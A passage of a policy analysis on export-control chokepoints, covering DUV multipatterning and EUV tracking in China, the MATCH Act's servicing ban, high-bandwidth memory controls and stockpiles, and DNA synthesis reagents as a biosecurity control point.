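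The controls also leave a gap in servicing. American engineers and companies are not allowed to maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research have complained about the difference.

### Printing fine lines with several DUV exposures

In the formula for output outside the regime, the units that producers can make without the controlled input come from these DUV machines, which build up one fine pattern from several coarse ones. TSMC used this technique, called multipatterning, for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, before EUV was ready.

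The simplest version of double patterning prints half of the lines, etches them, coats the wafer again, shifts it by half the spacing and prints the other half. That takes two masks, two exposures and two rounds of etching. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, every second line is in the wrong place.

Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory prints them at a spacing the machine can achieve and deposits a thin film over them. It then etches the film away everywhere except along the sides of each line, and removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the half-pitch falls from 40 nanometres to 20. A second round brings it to 10. This method produces only long, parallel, regularly spaced lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into the pieces a circuit requires.

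A layer that EUV prints with one exposure and one etch can take two to four DUV exposures, with several rounds of deposition and etching in between. Every added step takes time and could ruin the wafer. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40% for advanced chips made this way in China, compared with a usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one and half as many chips work, the factory needs six times as many exposures of that layer per working chip as an EUV factory.

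Multipatterning also shifts work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates Chinese deposition and etching tools as at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they are slower and hard to build in sufficient numbers. Without EUV, China therefore needs more of the tools that its own companies are best able to make.

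Estimates of the resulting output are scarce and uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not publish his calculations, and he had an interest in showing that his agency's controls were effective. The figure is also out of date, since Chinese factories were still adding DUV machines, buying more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. SMIC now uses its machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950 processor.

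The Center for a New American Security concluded that China could make enough chips this way to narrow its gap in computing power with the United States, despite low yields and high costs. The chips also use more electricity for the same work, but China is adding generating capacity at about ten times the American rate. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein is more pessimistic about China's prospects. He told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The two judgements are compatible, because more DUV machines let China make more chips of the present kind, but each chip falls further behind TSMC's as TSMC moves to finer patterns.

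Electron beams can draw finer lines without EUV. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced Xizhi, an electron-beam machine with a claimed line width of 8 nanometres. It needs no mask, but the beam has to trace the pattern point by point, whereas a scanner projects a whole pattern at once. CSIS considers such machines useful for research and for making masks, but far too slow to produce the number of chips that AI requires.

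### Tracking a few hundred machines

EUV machines are the clearest example of equipment that is hard to smuggle because it is so large and depends so heavily on its maker's engineers. Each machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It has about 100,000 components, and ASML ships it by air on several planes, according to SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*. An AI processor, by contrast, fits in a suitcase and passes through server makers and resellers before it reaches a user.

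In a series of meetings in 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. Bloomberg reported the talks in June, in a story that The Straits Times also ran as *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*. After one of the meetings, in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. ASML also said that it detects any interruption, odd behaviour or loss of connection across its machines, and that customers can't move one without its help.

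Other officials went further than Lutnick and told Bloomberg that ASML had exported transport equipment and components for EUV machines to Chinese customers, according to Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. They provided no records and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for one, to China, as IO+ reported in *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026).

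Nobody has published evidence for either accusation. ASML is also reporting on its own compliance, and no outside body has publicly confirmed its count. ASML's claim that a machine can't be moved without its staff is easier to believe, because moving one takes special equipment and many people. An independent inspection would be simple by the standards of export control, since it would cover 340 known machines at the plants of a few chipmakers.

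One EUV machine would matter a great deal if a Chinese factory could keep it running. If it exposed 100 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer needed 14 EUV layers, the factory could make 50,000 wafers a year. With 60 large processors on each wafer and half of them working, that would yield 1.5 million processors, several times Kessler's figure for all of Huawei in 2025. The factory would still need spare parts, tin, masks, photoresist and engineers who know the machine, and ASML is the main source of that knowledge.

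Parts are a more plausible route than whole machines because they are smaller and a broker can resell them without contacting the maker. ChinaTalk describes unauthorised sellers of tool parts as rampant in the chip industry, usually because someone has leaked a design to an unauthorised company. Retired machines could be another source. China reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older ASML tools, according to TrendForce, and a Reuters report of December 2025 mentioned help from former ASML engineers. Someone who wants to copy a design can learn from parts even if they will never work together. The SoylentNews article argues that nobody could assemble a machine from spare or scrap parts, which may be true of a machine fit for a factory.

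### Cutting off repairs

A ban on new DUV machines comes late because Chinese factories already have more than 300. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The installed machines would also wear out slowly. If 5% of 340 machines failed each year, 263 would still be running after five years, but if the end of repairs raised the failure rate to 25% a year, only 81 would be left.

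Sources disagree about how fast the machines would fail without maintenance. According to TrendForce's summary of a Center for a New American Security report, ASML normally maintains them about every six months, and the fleet would degrade sharply within a year without that work. IO+ estimates that yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk describes maintenance as constant, with ASML and Tokyo Electron staff stationed at the factories to calibrate tools and swap parts.

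ChinaTalk also explains why the machines might run for longer. ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, hired locally or employed by subcontractors, and a Chinese factory could offer them higher pay to stay. Only some specialists fly in from the Netherlands. Parts would be harder to replace than people, but a Beijing company, RSLaser, could supply some of the lasers. Chinese factories have gone on making advanced chips without engineers from the American toolmakers that withdrew, but this is only a rough precedent because Chinese firms have better substitutes for deposition and etching tools than for lithography machines.

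A repair ban could also spread knowledge of how the machines work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times, expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Without a ban, ASML's presence gives it some say over what happens to its machines.

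Congress has been considering such a ban in the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026). As introduced on 2 April 2026, the bill covered every DUV immersion machine regardless of performance and gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would impose its own on their companies. The US House of Representatives' later *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) extended the deadline to 240 days and replaced a flat policy of denying licences with a presumption of denial. Both versions would expire after five years and define servicing broadly enough to include software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice.

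By early December 2026, every lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the act every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on that year's version.

The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It prefers to decide licences case by case. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. Beijing also adopted decrees in 2026 that penalise foreign firms for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey one government without breaking another's law.

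A ban on DUV machines would also affect ordinary buyers, because China uses them to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Controls on EUV machines affect fewer other products, since almost all EUV customers make leading-edge chips. The repair ban is narrower than a full DUV ban only because it applies to listed factories.

### Light sources, mirrors and other parts

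Controls on machine parts, one step further up the supply chain, could stop Chinese factories from maintaining their DUV machines and slow Chinese companies that are trying to build their own lithography machines. The House committee noted that these companies lack optics of Zeiss's quality and so have turned to less efficient designs. It recommended controlling the most important components and regularly consulting the industry about which those are.

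Since October 2022 American suppliers have needed a licence for parts that they know will go into advanced chipmaking tools in China. The MATCH Act would go further. Its substitute text would require officials to review, within 90 days, which equipment and components should be controlled. It names electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, and certain power generators, matching networks, optics and lasers as candidates. An item would qualify if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials would repeat the review every year, so a part could stop qualifying once a Chinese supplier had caught up.

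The candidates differ greatly in how few companies make them and how many other industries buy them:

| Part | Main makers | Use outside lithography |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | ASML's Cymer, with lasers from Trumpf | None for the source; Trumpf also sells lasers for cutting metal |
| DUV light source | Cymer (United States), Gigaphoton (Japan); RSLaser in China | Little for sources of this grade |
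| EUV mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) | Almost none |
| Electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer flat | Several firms, mainly Japanese and American | Etching and deposition tools |
| Radio-frequency generators and matching networks | Several firms, mainly American and Japanese | Etching and deposition tools, display and solar panels |

EUV mirrors are the easiest of these to control. Zeiss SMT sells them only to ASML, so a ban on other sales costs it nothing, and the regime only needs to add Germany. EUV light sources are similar, since ASML makes them itself in the United States. But such a ban can't stop people who have worked on the parts from sharing what they know.

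DUV light sources wear out and need replacing, which makes them the most useful part to withhold from installed machines. An American company and a Japanese company make nearly all of them. ChinaTalk found the original bill too vague to show whether the two companies could still supply a factory that ASML was no longer allowed to service, and expected officials to enforce it only minimally. The substitute text sets the threshold for controlled American content at zero, so it seems to cover light sources that contain any. How well the rule worked would still depend on Japan's cooperation, and Chinese factories might get around it by buying from RSLaser, a Chinese laser maker.

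Chucks and generators, however, are used in thousands of machines unrelated to lithography, many of which make chips for cars or panels for televisions. Requiring a licence for every sale to China would overload the Bureau of Industry and Security with applications for harmless sales. Generators also make up a small part of a tool's cost, so by Marshall's reasoning a Chinese toolmaker could pay many times the normal price for a smuggled generator.

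For such general parts, the substitute text restricts sales based on who the buyer is. It counts every factory of a Chinese chip-equipment maker as a restricted facility and bars almost any item with American content from going there. A solar-panel factory could still buy a generator that a toolmaker in the same city could not, so officials would have to make sure the generator stayed where the exporter sent it. Because such parts have several suppliers and many legitimate buyers, this would be much the same work as tracking chips.

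## High-bandwidth memory

Chinese factories can make the logic chips for an AI processor with DUV machines, but the processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and three foreign companies make nearly all of it. Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence for any of the three to sell HBM to China. Chinese companies bought millions of units before the rule took effect, so signs of a shortage became clear only in 2026.

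### How a stack is built

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A factory makes DRAM on a wafer as dies, the small rectangles of silicon that become chips. For HBM, the factory also etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper, forming columns called through-silicon vias. The holes go only partway through the wafer, so the factory grinds down the back until each die is thinner than a sheet of paper, then etches it to expose the ends of the columns.

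The factory then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight, twelve or more of them, with tiny solder bumps connecting the columns of one die to those of the next. A logic die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-die stack has a 98% chance of being free of defects, 78% of the stacks work. At 95% per layer, only 54% do, so a newcomer with a slightly worse process loses far more of its output.

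Stacks are fast because they have many connections:

bandwidth = number of data connections × bits per second on each connection / 8

An HBM3 stack, a type first used in 2022, has 1,024 connections, each running at 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of 819 gigabytes a second (GB/s). An ordinary server memory module has 64 connections and reaches about 51 GB/s at the same speed per connection. Circuit boards can't carry a thousand wires per stack, so the stacks have to sit right beside the processor.

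Grunewald and Akula describe the history of HBM in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (AI Frontiers, 2026). SK Hynix developed the technology with the American chip designer AMD and made the first HBM in December 2013. AMD put it in a graphics card for video games in 2015, and Nvidia announced a data-centre chip with HBM the next year. Every major maker of AI chips now uses it, including Huawei. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of the wafers used for HBM, and SK Hynix has about half of the market.

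### Why processors wait for memory

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has far too many to keep on the processor itself. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / data read per token

If a chip reads 70 GB of weights per token and has 9.6 terabytes a second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, a single user gets at most 9,600 / 70 = 137 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic power wouldn't raise that limit. With 4 TB/s, the limit is 57 tokens a second.

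The real figure is somewhat lower, because the processor also has to read its stored notes on the conversation. But total output can be much higher when the chip serves many users together, because it reads the weights once to work out the next token for each user. Adding users raises total output until the arithmetic or the users' stored notes become the limit.

When a processor reads a long question, it handles the whole text at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit rather than memory bandwidth. Huawei has designed separate chips for reading questions and writing answers, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, a Korean article on Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek. The Ascend 950PR, for reading questions, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the 950DT, for writing answers and training models, has 4 TB/s. DeepSeek has announced that it will install 160,000 of the 950DT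 chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Software can reduce the need for bandwidth. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the chip reads per token, and 4 bits halves it again, with some loss of accuracy. Many models also use only a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time. Such techniques reduce the amount of the input per unit of product in the formula for output outside the regime. OhmyNews argues that they make slower, Chinese-made memory good enough for more tasks. Developers with the best memory can use them too, so Chinese companies would still be behind, but they could offer a usable service sooner.

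### The rule of December 2024

The American controls of 2022 and 2023 covered AI processors and the machines for making chips, but barely restricted memory. Huawei could design its own processor, have SMIC make it and buy the HBM from Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) formally ended this arrangement. The bureau said it acted because Chinese AI chips rely on imported HBM.

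The rule defines HBM by its bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a stack divided by its area. Any memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence. The bureau chose density because a chip designer could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. It noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The definition also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't escape the rule by changing the design slightly.

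A licence exception covers some memory below a second threshold of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. CSIS treats this threshold as the point where the country-wide ban starts, which is roughly how the rule works in practice. The densities below are based on typical dimensions for each kind of memory.

| Memory | Bandwidth per unit | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
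| GDDR6, used in gaming cards | 64 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.4 | Outside the HBM rule |
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Licence exception possible |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | Presumption of denial |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 110 to 120 mm² | About 7 | Presumption of denial |

HBM2 is close to the threshold. Its fastest version carries 307 GB/s, which works out at 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre of stack area. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* said when the rule came out that nobody knew which stack areas the officials had used. Officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2 exports under strict checks and to block everything newer.

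The licence requirement applies to sales to China, Macau and 23 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so Huawei can't legally buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. By default, officials approve applications for foreign-owned companies in China and deny the rest. The foreign direct product rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix, so these South Korean companies must comply with the controls whether or not their government adopts a similar rule.

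The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out the conditions of the exception for older memory. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of friendly countries. It must sell directly to the company that designs the finished chip and ship directly to the site that packages it, without using a distributor. The finished chip must fall below the performance limits for controlled AI processors. If the packaging company is neither American nor from a friendly country, the finished chips must come back to the seller, who counts the memory stacks in them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments until it has explained the difference, and if it can't, it has 60 days to report to the bureau. These rules amount to tracking HBM2 stack by stack, which is feasible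 only because few companies sell it and few sites package it.

The rule has two other gaps. A temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, lets companies keep using Chinese factories for HBM products whose final users are outside China, and for ordinary products such as consumer electronics. The rule also covers only HBM sold separately. Once a stack is part of a processor, the processor rules apply instead.

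### Thirteen million stacks

US officials signalled for nine months that a rule was coming, then gave HBM makers from its publication on 2 December until 31 December to comply, so Chinese buyers had plenty of warning. Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers had reportedly been buying ahead since early 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, which correctly predicted a rush in the last weeks.

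AI Frontiers puts the purchases during that last month at 7 million Samsung stacks, worth over $1 billion, and earlier purchases by Huawei and Baidu at another 6 million. Grunewald and Akula calculate that the stock would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Each processor uses eight stacks, so the figure holds only if Huawei received all 13 million and wasted none. Elsewhere in the article they assume that 70% of packaged chips work, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 million processors.

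How long Huawei's stock of high-bandwidth memory lasts depends on how many logic chips the company can get. At 200,000 working processors a year, the upper limit Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress for 2025, Huawei would use about 2.3 million stacks a year, and the stock would last almost six years. At 600,000 processors a year, it would last less than two. The controls on lithography machines therefore delay the effect of the memory control. As SMIC improves its yield and adds DUV machines, Huawei uses up its memory faster.

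Grunewald and Akula want future controls to come with as little notice as possible, even if allies have less time to agree. Their argument is persuasive for HBM. Washington could already reach Samsung through the foreign direct product rule, and on their figures an immediate ban would have kept 7 million stacks out of China, enough for 875,000 processors before waste. The bureau's reason for the delay was that exporters needed time to classify their goods and adapt. Surprise would be riskier for controls on chipmaking tools, because Japan and the Netherlands license their own companies' exports. Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that the success of the whole package depended on partners cooperating.

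### Memory attached to another chip

The exclusion of HBM that is already part of a processor makes sense for ordinary trade, since the processor is subject to its own performance limits. But in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited the exclusion by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors that looked legal to export. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and use it in AI processors.

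SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, judged that this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, and more recent reporting casts doubt on the judgement. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an autumn 2026 investigation by the technology publication The Information, which describes HBM entering China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong. A broker in Shenzhen said the price was "about $4,000", presumably for one stack. In late 2024, Chinese buyers had paid roughly $150 a stack, though probably for an older generation.

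At $4,000 each, the eight stacks for an Ascend 910C would cost $32,000, about twice what the finished board sells for in China. Nobody can build a 910C profitably at that price, so Huawei must be using memory it already has in stock or cheaper, older stacks. The 950DT sells for about $37,000, so a version with four smuggled stacks would need $16,000 of memory, leaving $21,000 for everything else.

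Grunewald and Akula recommend that the bureau warn chipmakers and packaging companies to watch for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove. They also recommend investigating the companies involved and using the fines to pay people who report smuggling. The warnings would be most useful to packaging companies, because few companies can attach HBM to a processor and all of them would notice an order for a weak processor surrounded by costly memory.

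Since January 2026, Chinese buyers have also had a legal way to import memory attached to processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar processors from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Eligible processors can have up to 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, well above the 4 TB/s of Huawei's 950DT. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must check the chips before export.

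An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, a generation of memory that no Chinese company may buy separately. Every 100,000 H200s that China imports therefore bring in 600,000 stacks. Supporters of the sales hope that buyers who can get Nvidia's chips won't want Huawei's. Grunewald and Akula think this makes strict HBM controls more important, because the controls keep Huawei's chips from catching up. But if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, selling H200s and restricting HBM work against each other.

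### Older and slower memory

HBM2 is the only generation that Chinese companies can still legally buy as separate stacks, and they cannot buy it for AI processors. Huawei had already switched to HBM2E for its Ascend 910B before the rule. Eight HBM2 stacks would provide about 2 TB/s, or 29 tokens a second in the example above, so even unlimited access to HBM2 would not make up for losing the newer generations.

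The HBM rule doesn't cover graphics memory, and Chinese buyers can get it in large quantities. A gaming card carries up to about 16 of these chips. Matching the 950DT's bandwidth would take more than 60, and that many don't fit around one processor. Graphics memory can still work well for smaller models, or for the initial processing of a question, which depends less on bandwidth. It works least well as a substitute for HBM in large models, which are the control's main target.

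### Tools for making HBM in China

The December 2024 rule also added two kinds of etching tool to the controlled list, to keep Chinese companies from making HBM themselves. One makes the deep holes for the copper columns, and the other exposes the columns' ends after grinding. The rule covers a hole-making tool only if it can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. These limits are meant to exclude tools for older products.

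Grunewald and Akula point out several omissions. The rule doesn't cover machines for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM will probably need. Hybrid bonding makes stacks thinner by joining the copper of neighbouring dies directly instead of through solder bumps. Companies based in Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from much of the rule and can still sell older DUV immersion machines that memory makers use. The bureau also left CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, off the list of companies that need special permission to buy American goods. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

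Rhodium Group also noted that CXMT was missing from the list, but thought the omission was deliberate because the bureau was relying on the new controls on etching tools to hold CXMT back. The bureau had named XMC, another Chinese company developing HBM, as one of 16 companies under the strictest restrictions.

Washington tightened its controls on CXMT soon afterwards. According to TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025), rules announced on 15 January 2025 covered all of the company's manufacturing processes, including one already in mass production. American toolmakers began withdrawing their staff from its factories in mid-February, and TrendForce expected output to fall as a result. These rules weaken the complaint about the list, at least for American suppliers, but they don't affect the gap for Japanese and Dutch ones. Grunewald and Akula would put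 CXMT on the list and, as a last resort, withdraw Japan's exemption. Japanese law makes it hard for the government to restrict sales to one named company, so Tokyo couldn't simply copy an American listing.

### A stock that runs out

The controls on lithography machines and on memory both left China with a large stock. Every processor Huawei sells uses up some of the memory, while a DUV machine bought in 2023 can still be printing chips in 2035. The HBM control therefore has almost no visible effect at first, then takes effect quickly as the stock runs out.

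In the previous section's example, one diverted EUV machine could support 1.5 million processors a year. With eight stacks in each processor, a smuggler would have to bring in 12 million stacks every year to match that. They would be easy to hide, since all 12 million contain only about a cubic metre of silicon. Unlike the machine, they also need no engineers or spare parts, so Washington has no equivalent of a repair ban to shorten their useful life. But the smuggler has to keep finding sellers, and with only three makers, each large sale leaves a record in somebody's accounts.

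Stockpiled memory also goes out of date. The stacks Chinese companies bought in 2024 were mainly from Samsung's older generations, and newer stacks have more than twice the bandwidth. Processors made with the older memory fall further behind Nvidia's even before the stockpile runs out.

### Has memory limited Huawei's output?

Logic chips probably limited processor production in 2025. SMIC's yields were low, and the 200,000 processors Kessler estimated would have used only a fraction of the large memory stock.

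Memory appeared to have become scarce by the autumn of 2026. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers had come to rely on grey-market HBM, which typically cost them several times what buyers elsewhere paid. The Standard carried the report in September as *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, before the product went on sale. The price of its older 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

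Part of the rise comes from a worldwide shortage, because AI companies want more HBM than the three makers can produce. The gap between the Chinese price and the price elsewhere is better evidence of the control's effect, since the shortage affects both. A severalfold gap can raise the cost of a card substantially. If memory normally makes up half of a card's cost and its price triples, the card costs twice as much to make. Huawei's price increases were smaller than that, so it was probably still using some cheaper memory, accepting a lower profit, or had already charged for scarcity in its earlier prices.

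A more direct sign came in November, when Huawei was reportedly telling some clients to find their own HBM for the processors they ordered, according to Stan. A company would be unlikely to do this if it had enough memory for all its logic chips. Another possible motive is to pass the legal risk of buying smuggled stacks to clients. The claim about Huawei's clients rests on one news report, and nobody has published a count of processors that Huawei failed to make for lack of memory.

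It is also unclear where the memory in Huawei's newest chips comes from. Huawei describes the HBM in its 950 series as its own technology, but hasn't said who makes it or where. It could be existing stock under a new name, smuggled stacks, or the first output of a Chinese factory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, concluded that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume as of late November.

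## DNA synthesis reagents and enzymes

Many companies sell the chemicals that laboratories use to make DNA, and drug makers buy them in large quantities, whereas high-bandwidth memory has three makers and almost no use outside AI. American and British guidance still recommends that some reagent sellers check their customers, because a laboratory with its own synthesizer can make DNA without placing an order that anyone could screen.

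### What each method uses up

In standard synthesis, a DNA strand grows one letter at a time on a solid support, usually beads of porous glass or plastic. Each phosphoramidite carries one of the four DNA letters and a temporary cap that stops a second letter from joining too early. In each cycle, the machine removes the cap from the end of the strand, attaches the next phosphoramidite, blocks any strands that did not receive it and stabilises the new link. It rinses the beads with solvent between steps and cuts the strand from the support after the last letter.

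Chemical DNA synthesis uses up phosphoramidites, solid supports, a few helper chemicals and large amounts of very pure solvent. Cassey (2025), in *Oligonucleotide manufacturing innovation*, reports that making one strand of a drug takes 50 to 150 chemical reactions. Drug companies use an average of 4,300 kilograms of materials to make one kilogram of oligonucleotide.

Because the steps follow one another, small failures add up:

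share of strands that reach full length = p^(n − 1)

If each letter has a 99% chance of being added successfully, about 83% of 20-letter DNA strands and 30% of 120-letter strands come out complete. At 98%, the figure for 120 letters drops to 9%. Buyers therefore pay for high-purity reagents, and a new supplier with a slightly worse product has trouble selling it for long strands. A new memory maker has a similar problem, because it loses more of its stacks with each added layer.

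Enzymatic synthesis follows a similar cycle in water. The usual enzyme, terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase (TdT), attaches letters to the end of an existing strand. It naturally keeps adding them, so companies supply letters with a removable block and have engineered versions of the enzyme that accept these blocked letters. The machine adds one blocked letter, washes away the leftovers, removes the block and starts again. This method consumes the engineered enzyme, blocked letters, short starter strands and water-based solutions. According to Cassey, additions still fail too often to produce drug-grade strands without separate purification.

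A different enzymatic method copies a template, which is an existing strand with the matching sequence. It works well for making many copies of a short piece, but someone has to make the template first.

### Who makes the inputs

There seem to be no reliable public market shares for phosphoramidites, solid supports or engineered enzymes, either by company or by country. Phosphoramidite makers include Thermo Fisher Scientific in the United States, Merck in Germany, LGC in Britain and Hongene Biotech in China. GII lists at least eleven makers. As a rough estimate of concentration, exactly eleven makers of equal size would give a Herfindahl index of 909, compared with 3,913 for high-bandwidth memory. Unequal shares would raise that figure, and unlisted makers would lower it.

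Even good sales figures would be a poor guide for biosecurity. Drug makers buy modified phosphoramidites, which help a drug survive in the body, and a ranking by sales would largely reflect those purchases. It would also miss anything a DNA company makes for its own use.

The evidence on trends is better. Carothers (2025) explains in *Oligonucleotides* that phosphoramidites used to be scarce because demand was low, manufacturing was complex and few suppliers met the required standard. Growing demand for oligonucleotide drugs has since attracted investment, which is easing the shortage and lowering prices. Cassey likewise calls the supply chain well established and expanding. Regulators have approved about 20 oligonucleotide drugs, almost 60% in the five years before mid-2025, and some newer ones treat common conditions such as high cholesterol. If demand keeps rising, the number of suppliers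 is more likely to grow than to shrink.

Solid supports are a smaller market. Cytiva, part of the American company Danaher, and Nitto Denko of Japan sell polymer supports, and LGC sells porous glass ones. No public count shows whether a few firms dominate.

Engineered enzymes probably come from the fewest firms, but they are the hardest input to count because most never reach the open market. DNA Script, a French company, supplies its own reagents for its benchtop machine. Others, such as Ansa Biotechnologies and Elegen in the United States, use enzymes in their own plants and sell the finished DNA. A rule on enzyme sales would not cover these companies, and a government could check only their DNA sales.

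Governments used to focus biological controls on equipment such as fermenters, high-containment facilities and specialised filters, most of which came from relatively few countries, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. By contrast, it described gene synthesis machines and their reagents as widely available.

### Generic reagents and proprietary kits

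The most important distinction for policy is between reagents that work in many companies' machines and those that work in only one. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), written for DNA sellers, machine makers and laboratories, the US Department of Health and Human Services uses the term "proprietary and sole-use reagents" for reagents that are available only from the company that makes the machine and have no common use except running that machine.

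Standard phosphoramidites fail both conditions, since many companies sell them and drug makers, DNA providers and university laboratories all use them. Solvents fail even more clearly, because acetonitrile, the main one, is also routine in laboratories that don't work with DNA. DNA Script's kits appear to meet both conditions. Some products fall in between, such as a branded mixture that a laboratory could replace with another company's. The definition sensibly excludes these, because a buyer refused by one seller could buy from another.

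Controlling a proprietary kit would do little to reduce output outside the regime, even though the kit has only one supplier. In the formula for that output, M, the supply from makers the control doesn't reach, is zero as long as the kit maker's own government takes part. But B, the output producers can manage without the input, is nearly as large as total output, because almost everyone makes DNA with phosphoramidites or orders it by post. Suppose a single firm's kits produce 1% of the short strands made outside the regime. Withholding them would cut output by at most 1%, and by less if the users ordered the same strands from a provider.

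A synthesizer that runs only on its maker's kits stops working when the supply of kits ends, so the seller has some influence over how each machine is used for as long as it lasts. The same is true of spare parts for lithography machines. Controls on kits are therefore a way to monitor particular machines, but they can't limit the world's supply of synthetic DNA.

### The review of more than 200 points of control

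According to the Institute for Progress's 2026 field guide, Sentinel Bio's comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points of intervention took several months and involved a biosecurity research consultancy and three contractors. It extended an earlier report by RAND, an American research organisation. The guide praises that report but doesn't name it. A related RAND publication, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025), proposes a method for judging which life-science technologies become more worrying as they mature, but nothing in the guide identifies it as the earlier report.

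None of the alternatives looked as promising as synthetic DNA, for three reasons. One was that engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic almost always takes synthetic DNA, whereas many other inputs matter only for a narrow class of threats. The guide's example is specialised laboratory mice, which a malicious researcher could avoid by choosing a pathogen that doesn't require them.

Another factor was that customers can't easily make accurate gene-length DNA at home. The guide contrasts this with LB broth, the standard food for laboratory bacteria, which hobbyists often mix from ordinary ingredients. Restricting the companies that sell it would therefore achieve little.

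The remaining reason was that only a seller of DNA can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences, in addition to checking the customer as any seller could.

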